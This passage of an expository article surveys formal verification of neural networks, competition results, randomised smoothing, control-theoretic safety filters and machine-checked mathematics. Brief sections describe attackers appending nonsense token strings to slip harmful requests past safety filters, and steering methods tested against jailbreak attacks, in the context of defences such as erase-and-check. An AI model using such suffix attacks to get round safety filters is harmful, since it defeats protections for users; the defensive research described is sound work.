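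Some verifiers avoid the split by bounding the ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the second neuron never rises above the line 0.5x or falls below the line x − 0.5. So y is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This again gives the exact range.

### Branch and bound

Lower limits from straight lines can be too loose. If the first neuron is ReLU(x − 0.3) instead of ReLU(x), both neurons switch on partway through the region. The best lower limit from straight lines is −0.15, although y never falls below 0. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, y is ReLU(x − 0.3), which can't be negative, and above 0.5 it is always 0.2.

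*Branch and bound* repeats this procedure automatically. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the condition. Otherwise it splits the region, or splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, and tries again on each part. It finishes when it has proved the condition for every part or found a counterexample.

Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since a lower bound of −0.5 does not show whether y can be negative. Branch and bound can be sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

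Verification can take a lot of computation because some neurons can be either on or off within the region. With k such neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, about a million for 20 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, but no known method does so for every network.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known fast general solution. 3-SAT, another problem in this family, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause can subtract their sum from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable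 can rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a set of 100 test networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. Three verifiers solved all 100 that year. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

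### What verifiers achieve in competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers give each tool an *instance*, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and an unanswered instance scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

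The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. In July 2026 there were 24 regular and six extended benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table covers the regular benchmarks. It includes the seven tools ranked in 2025 and the newcomer that finished second in 2026.

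| Tool | Score, 2025 | Solved, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (52.7%) |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) |
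| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 (40.9%) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 (16.6%) |

α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved roughly 95% of the regular instances in 2025. The slightly lower share in 2026 doesn't mean that it got worse, because the organisers had added harder benchmarks.

These percentages depend on which instances the benchmarks include. Nearly a third of the 2026 instances come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, and without it the winner's share is 91%. Several image benchmarks, however, leave out the instances that a basic method could already prove, which lowers the share solved. The share solved is therefore not the share of ordinary images that a verifier could handle.

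The largest network in either year was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Smaller networks can be harder to verify. The same tool solved 80% of instances on a benchmark of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Difficulty depends less on size than on how many neurons can switch between on and off within the region.

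Progress on older problems has been fast. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has been a standard test since 2017. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit for each instance.

### The cost in accuracy

Developers can make proofs easier by training networks to resist small changes to their inputs, but this usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

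| Images and permitted change per value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each proof here covers only one image, so a user would have to run the verifier again for a new photograph.

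### Points for answers without proofs

Under the competition's scoring, an answer gains points on average if its chance of being correct is above 93.75%, by the same calculation as for exam penalties. A tool whose answers are right 95% of the time gains an average of two points per answer, even if it hasn't proved any of them.

NNV's developers added a method for large networks that uses conformal prediction. They acknowledge that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. The rules have no separate category for such answers, so a probabilistic "the property holds" gets the same 10 points as a proof.

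In the 2025 results on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances. The two tools must therefore have earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. NNV came first on this benchmark, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. The conformal method may not be the cause of the contradictions, since the description by NNV's developers doesn't specify where they used it.

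SobolBox is a clearer case because its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the text classifiers in 2025, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 instances and found that 433 properties held. SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs, so at least 362 of them contradicted counterexamples that had earned α,β-CROWN points. The organisers penalised only 21 of SobolBox's answers on that benchmark.

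The cause was partly a strict rule for checking counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues also published a ranking that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. In that ranking, incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from zero to 19 for NNV, and NNV fell behind nnenum.

### When the arithmetic differs

The tolerance was necessary because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders.

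*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), a message to participants, described inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another. Proofs have the same problem because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, so their proofs apply to an idealised network. If the proof leaves only a tiny margin, the network running on a real chip could still break the condition. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step, and PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

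For 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated region. They ran the network in one fixed software environment and accepted discrepancies of up to 0.0001 in the output. A counterexample that needed this allowance still earned points, but it couldn't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible but don't settle the borderline cases, because the reference environment also rounds numbers.

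### Bugs in verifiers

Even in exact arithmetic, a sound method can be implemented incorrectly. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the hardest instances, there may be no other tool that can find one.

One way to test whether a verifier claims false proofs is to give it problems with hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In 2025 every instance had one, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 instances, of which the team's own verifier, α,β-CROWN, got one wrong and NeuralSAT got eight wrong.

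Across the regular benchmarks in 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A new tool, Agate, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A verifier can also inherit errors from other software. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, involving Marabou, which came third that year. On one benchmark, Marabou translated the problem for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to check whether any counterexample existed. Gurobi could report that there were none on instances where counterexamples were expected. A rival team discovered the error.

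Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of its 3,108 answers on the regular benchmarks was found to be incorrect. That is a good record, but it doesn't prove the tool sound, because some of its claims may have counterexamples that nobody has found.

A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, like the extra numbers that certify a greatest common divisor. In the two-neuron example, the proof would consist of the split at 0.5 and the expression for y on each side. Such proofs can be very long for real networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while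 adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition's organisers don't yet require such proofs but hope to eventually.

### What the property leaves out

A robustness proof for a photograph shows that a network gives it the same label under every small change to the image, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. If a network has learned to label wolves as huskies, a verifier may well prove that it labels a particular wolf as a husky under every such change.

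The regions are also small. One benchmark tests whether a robot's classifier keeps the same label when its camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances in 2026, but a robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use.

It would be more useful to prove that a car's vision system detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Nobody can state this as a formal property, because there is no definition of "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Pedestrians differ in size and clothing, and some are half hidden behind parked cars, so no simple rule covers all the images that contain them.

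Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using a second network that generates images. In one, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can check that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator for every input in a small range. This property is precise, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces it, and the estimate may be wrong if the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance.

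Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state, for example, what the advice should be when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Such properties also suit networks that act as controllers, although a proof about the network alone does not show how the aircraft will move.

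### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a probabilistic guarantee without looking inside the network. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how far an image can change without changing this label.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the noisy copies a certain label with probability p. Changing the image by a distance d (the square root of the sum of squared changes) also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the label's probability can fall. Whatever the network, the new probability is at least

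Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. This stays above one half, so the majority label can't change, as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The theorem is exact, but the method has to estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation as for a clean test pass. The safe distance is then about 3.8σ. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one applies to the particular image, not to an average over images.

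The amount of computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because the method only has to run the network. But each certified prediction takes thousands of runs, and the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's single answer. More noise allows larger safe distances but usually lowers accuracy, because noisy images are harder to classify.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is large if confined to a few pixels, but spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, it alters each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

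### How far these methods reach towards language models

Language models are *transformers*, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are often loose. VNN-COMP includes two small image transformers with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. The designers of the two image transformers replaced layer normalisation with an alternative that is simpler to analyse. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in 2026.

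Another tool, ACT, got credit for all 200, but that result may be unreliable. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

The competition's text classifiers pose a different difficulty. They are meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. To specify what should count as the same request, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting lists.

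A proof for the box covers those rewordings and everything between them, but another rewording could fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A counterexample can be hard to interpret too, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but this alone doesn't show that any real sentence would be misclassified.

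Methods that only run a model can scale further if the property is simple enough. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, erase-and-check, for filters that block harmful requests. An attacker may try to get a request past the filter by adding a string of nonsense to the end. To protect against strings of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version.

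If the filter flags the original request, no added string of up to 20 tokens can get that request through, because one of the versions checked is the original. This holds for a filter of any size, as long as it always gives the same result for the same text. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without an added string, or requests that an attacker rewrites instead of adding to. Checking more versions gives the filter more chances to block a harmless request by mistake.

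## Proofs about feedback loops that contain neural networks

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next sensor reading. A proof about a neural network's individual outputs therefore doesn't show whether a system the network controls will behave well. Control theory can be used to prove properties of behaviour over time, such as that a system will settle at a target or never enter a forbidden region.

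Engineers call the process under control the *plant*, whether it is a room, a pendulum or an aircraft. Its *state* is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. A *plant model* is a set of equations that describe how the state changes under each control action.

### Lyapunov functions and a biased sensor

A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls steadily as the system runs. If an engineer can find one, it proves that the system will settle at the target, so there is no need to calculate its path.

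Consider the plant x' = x + u, where x is the state, x' is its rate of change and u is the control action. The target is x = 0. Without control, x moves away from zero ever faster. The controller u = −2x changes the equation to x' = −x. For V = x²,

V' = 2x × x' = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere except at the target. The system therefore settles at 0 from any starting point.

If the sensor reads b too high, then u = −2(x + b) and the equation becomes x' = −x − 2b. The quantity (x + 2b)² falls just as steadily as V did before, so the loop is still stable, but it settles at x = −2b instead of zero. With b = 0.1, it settles at −0.2. The final error is twice the sensor's because the plant tends to move away from zero on its own. With a stronger controller, u = −11(x + b), the loop settles at −0.11, and no increase in strength can bring the error below 0.1. As with the heater's thermometer,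 the loop contains no information that would reveal the bias.

An engineer who knows a limit on the sensor error can still prove that the system will get close to its target. If the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, x² falls whenever x is more than 0.2 from the target, so the system ends up within about 0.2 of it.

The proof also depends on the plant model. If the real plant is x' = 3x + u, the controller u = −2x gives x' = x, and the state grows without bound. The same proof works for any plant x' = ax + u with a below 2. An engineer who knows only that a is at most 1.5 therefore has a proof that covers the real plant.

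### Learning a Lyapunov function

When the controller is a neural network, researchers can rarely write down a suitable V by hand, so they train a second network to act as V, often together with the controller. The loss penalises sampled states from which V does not fall. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, point out that a training loss of zero establishes the conditions only at the samples. V could still rise between them.

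They therefore follow training with a proof. They divide the region of interest into boxes, and for each box an optimiser calculates an upper limit on the change in V over one time step. The calculation represents the networks' ReLU neurons exactly and replaces the plant's equations with straight-line bounds. If the limit is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. If some boxes fail, training resumes with extra states from the failed check.

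Even if V falls throughout the region, the system could leave the region and enter states that the proof doesn't cover. To rule this out, Ledesma Martin and Pauli find the smallest value of V among the states outside the region that the system could reach in one step. A system that starts inside with a lower V can't leave, because V would have to rise. The states inside the region where V is below this value form a certified *region of attraction*, from which the system is sure to approach the target.

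The method requires a known plant model and leaves out a small zone around the target, where V changes too slowly for a reliable numerical check. The proof can therefore show that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges exactly to the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli applied the method to an inverted pendulum and a path-following system.

General verifiers can handle the same problem. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine the plant, the controller and V into a single formula and check whether it keeps the same sign throughout a box. They do this with α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP, which uses branch and bound and can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once.

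The size of the certified region matters as well as the validity of the proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) changed how training selects its sample states and obtained regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than earlier methods. Its checks ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older general-purpose solver. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, however, the region filled less than 1% of the space searched in training.

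These networks are still very small. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier that took 1,519 seconds to check a Lyapunov function with 80 neurons, a problem on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. The comparison somewhat favours Hyperlyve, because α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped regions, so the researchers had to split each of its problems into several. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by also using limits on how quickly the network's slope can change. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but far fewer are needed.

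The plant in a proof can also be an approximation. VNN-COMP includes a Lyapunov benchmark for a small drone, and Kaulen and colleagues explain that its plant is a neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but a proof applies to a real drone only if someone has bounded the difference between the network and the drone.

### Reachability analysis

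*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in at each moment, given a range of starting states. If this set never touches the forbidden region, the system is safe for the period covered. Unlike a Lyapunov function, reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, often a few seconds.

Small overestimates make this difficult because they grow with each step. Suppose the controller u = −2x acts on the earlier plant in steps of a tenth of a second, so that the next state is x + 0.1(x + u) = 0.9x. If x starts between 1.0 and 1.2, it will be between 0.90 and 1.08 after one step. A crude tool might bound x and u separately, with u between −2.4 and −2.0. It would then combine the largest x with the largest u, although they can't occur together, and calculate a range from 0.86 to 1.12. That range is 0.26 wide, up from 0.20 at the start, while the true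 range has shrunk to 0.18. After 20 steps the true range is 0.024 wide and the calculated one is about 38 wide.

Better tools track how the control action depends on the state, and split the starting range into smaller pieces when the result is still too loose. The calculation needs a plant model and limits on any disturbances. If the sensor is imperfect, the range of readings the controller might receive must include the possible error.

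### The ARCH competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying systems that change over time, holds an annual competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same benchmarks. The controlled systems have up to 12 state variables, and no controller has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers.

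The table gives some of the 2026 results for three tools. The fourth, immrax, attempted only six problems.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
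| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. Together, the tools proved 14 and found counterexamples for seven. Docking remained unsolved, although JuliaReach proved it after halving the range of starting speeds. CORA proved the cart-and-pole problem only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states. The returning tools' results were essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some large gains in speed.

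The robot results show how much training can affect verification time. CORA's proof took 412 seconds for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second, which was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points.

The single pendulum benchmark shows how a verdict can depend on the description of the loop. The controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum stays within its limits. immrax can't represent this delay, so it modelled a controller that responds continuously, and found a starting point from which the pendulum doesn't reach the safe range in time. Both verdicts can be right because they apply to different versions of the loop.

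The second example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The tools proved that the pilot's aircraft stays clear if it is initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5. At 22.5, the system is safe if the pilot always responds with the middle of the accelerations the advice allows, but unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst one. A certificate for this system therefore has to include an assumption about the pilot.

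### Barrier functions and safety filters

A *barrier function* h measures how far a system is from danger. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The system stays safe if

h' ≥ −γh

at all times, for some positive number γ. This allows h to fall quickly when it is large but not to fall at all once it reaches zero.

A *safety filter* uses this condition to check a controller's commands while the system is running. Suppose the plant x' = x + u must keep x ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x and γ = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ 1 − 2x. If a learned controller proposes u = 0.5 at x = 0.8, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value, −0.6. The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller proposes, so nobody has to verify the network.

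A biased sensor can make the filter fail. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, a controller that pushes against the limit can take the system to x = 1.2. An engineer who knows that the error is at most 0.1 can design the filter for the worst case so that the limit holds. When the sensor reads 0.1 too high, this filter stops the system earlier than necessary, at 0.6.

The filter also needs a wide enough range of commands. If u can't go below −0.5, no command can stop the state from rising at x = 0.8, so the filter has to intervene earlier. One solution is a backup controller that engineers have already shown to be safe. The system may use the learned controller only while the backup could still take over in time.

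*Run-time assurance* is the general name for arrangements in which a monitor accepts a command if it passes a test and otherwise hands control to a backup. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires a correct monitor, a safe backup and conditions under which switching preserves safety. In practice, the guarantee also depends on how accurate the model and state estimates are and how often the system takes readings.

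A safety filter can prevent violations without ensuring that the system completes its task. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) tested a learned controller that turns a simulated spacecraft while keeping it from pointing in a forbidden direction. Adding a barrier filter eliminated all violations in the random trials, but in some runs the spacecraft still failed to settle at the target, which the researchers traced to the learned controller.

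### Flight tests on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a barrier-based filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly predicts where the aircraft would go if this turn began immediately, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along that path. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

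command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. The backup has a weight of 5% when βh is 3 and full control when h reaches zero, so the pilot feels a gradual push instead of a sudden takeover.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those limits. It also stayed on the correct side of a virtual fence when the pilot tried to roll towards it. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter had kept its own commands within the limits, but it modelled the aircraft's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, and the real response is more complicated.

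The 14 successful trials are weak evidence on their own. Even if they were independent and sampled from the conditions of use, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance has to come from the theorem, which applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues cite theoretical work on extending such guarantees to more complex systems, and they suggest preventing the overshoots with a larger safety margin or a better model.

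No AI flew the aircraft in these tests, but in an earlier simulation a neural network controlled a detailed model of the same aircraft, built from flight data. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related filter avoided both another aircraft and the restricted areas after the researchers tuned the filter's parameters.

### Drones with unreliable positions

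In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied the effect of sensor errors. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, each with a learned controller that decides every second whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They corrupted the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres and their speed readings by up to 2 metres per second, choosing the errors that would best hide danger. They defined a near-collision as two drones passing within 100 metres of each other.

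The study compared two filters that both begin by working out the most dangerous situation consistent with the readings. The first filter overrides any action that fails a barrier condition, which allows h to shrink by at most 20% per second. The second does not override actions but gives the learned controller the worst-case positions as input.

The barrier filter made no measurable difference to safety, whereas correcting the input reduced near-collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode. Zongo and Wei explain that the barrier condition covers only the next second, so the filter's overrides interrupted learned manoeuvres that take several seconds. They add that only the barrier filter comes with a formal guarantee, so a regulator who requires proof might still prefer it. However, the filter's prediction assumes that the other drone keeps its speed during the next second,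 which may not be true when every drone is adjusting its speed.

Correcting the input works only if the assumed limit on the sensor error is realistic. The results above assume errors of up to 70% of the maximum. When Zongo and Wei assumed only 10%, near-collisions stayed high once the actual errors reached 25%. When the positions were accurate, correcting the input raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode.

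### Treating text generation as a control problem

Some researchers have applied barrier functions to language models. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to keep a toxicity score below a threshold. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether its response is unsafe. Each method needs something that corresponds to each part of a control loop.

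| Part of the loop | Singh and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The vectors that represent the words | The model's internal numbers at each new word |
| Plant model | Smooth equations, with the network's layers treated as time | A local approximation in which the filter can set each change freely |
| Sensor | A toxicity score for the last vector | A classifier trained on safe and unsafe responses |
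| Control action | A change to the first vector | A change to the internal numbers |

Singh and colleagues prove that the score stays below the threshold by a chosen margin, provided the process remains in a region where the filter can influence it. They state that the result applies to their equations and score, not to a deployed language model. The equations don't include the separate layers or random word choice of real models.

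Their experiment used a toy transformer with two tokens. In 150 trials, the score never crossed the threshold, but it entered the safety margin in 1.3% of them. The theorem assumes continuous control, whereas the program acted in small steps. Singh and colleagues think this is a plausible cause of the margin breaches but haven't confirmed it. An ordinary barrier filter also kept the score below the threshold, though its median closest approach was 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the new filter.

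Tran and colleagues tested their method on language models from four families. It substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack designed to elicit harmful answers, and it ran 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. These results are experimental, and the proof behind the method is much weaker than the proof for an aircraft. The plant model describes only one small step, and Tran and colleagues say they don't use it to predict the whole response. An aircraft's equations of motion, in contrast, let Guardrails check an entire turn before it begins.

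The guarantee also holds only if the classifier captures the intended meaning of "safe". It learned from labels for whole responses, so every word of an unsafe response counted as unsafe during training, including a harmless opening. Singh and colleagues show how to allow for sensor error when their filter runs on an approximation of a toxicity classifier. If the approximation is never off by more than 0.04 from the classifier's score, a margin of 0.1 still leaves a margin of 0.06. But nobody has a similar limit on the gap between a classifier's score and what people would judge to be toxic.

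A barrier function for truth would have the same problem. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether forecasts would prove correct, and a filter could keep the probe's score above 0.5. The certificate would cover only the score, so where the probe was wrong, the filter could steer the model away from a true answer. Steering might also favour states that the probe scores too highly, much as picking the best of 32 answers favoured those that Balaji's verifiers scored too highly.

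Control guarantees fit an AI agent's actions better when the limit is easy to define and measure. Suppose an agent pays invoices from a budget of £500, and a filter blocks any payment larger than h, the money left. The state is the account balance, the plant model is subtraction, and the sensor is the bank's record. As long as the record is complete, total spending can't exceed £500, whatever the agent does. If a pending payment of £50 is missing from the record, spending could reach £550. The filter would also approve a forged invoice for £100, because its guarantee covers only the total.

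## The record of machine-checked mathematics written by AI

Checking a theorem of pure mathematics requires no plant model or sensor, because the theorem's objects are completely defined. A computer can check every step of a proof, and if the proof passes and the checker is sound, the theorem follows from the axioms. The certificate covers that particular output, whether a careful expert or a language model that often makes mistakes wrote it.

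### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, gives an example two lines long:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms demo_honest
```

In the first line, `2 + 2 = 4` is the statement and `rfl` is the proof, which works only if both sides compute to the same value. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. These rules turn 2 + 2 into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, which is 4. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject the proof. The second line prints the axioms the theorem depends on, and here there are none.

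The *proof kernel* is the small program inside Lean that makes this decision. The rest of Lean, which is much larger, translates what people write into the kernel's language and helps them find proofs. If that part of Lean or an AI model makes a wrong step, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be correct.

Longer proofs can cite theorems that the kernel has already checked. Most of these are in Mathlib, a shared library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code.

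### What AI systems have proved

People used to write formal proofs by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In March 2026 Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof of the corresponding result in 24 dimensions. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that AI produced in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems on paper.

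AI systems have also proved new theorems. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, told Axios that the system had sometimes solved open research problems in about 24 hours without help.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line.

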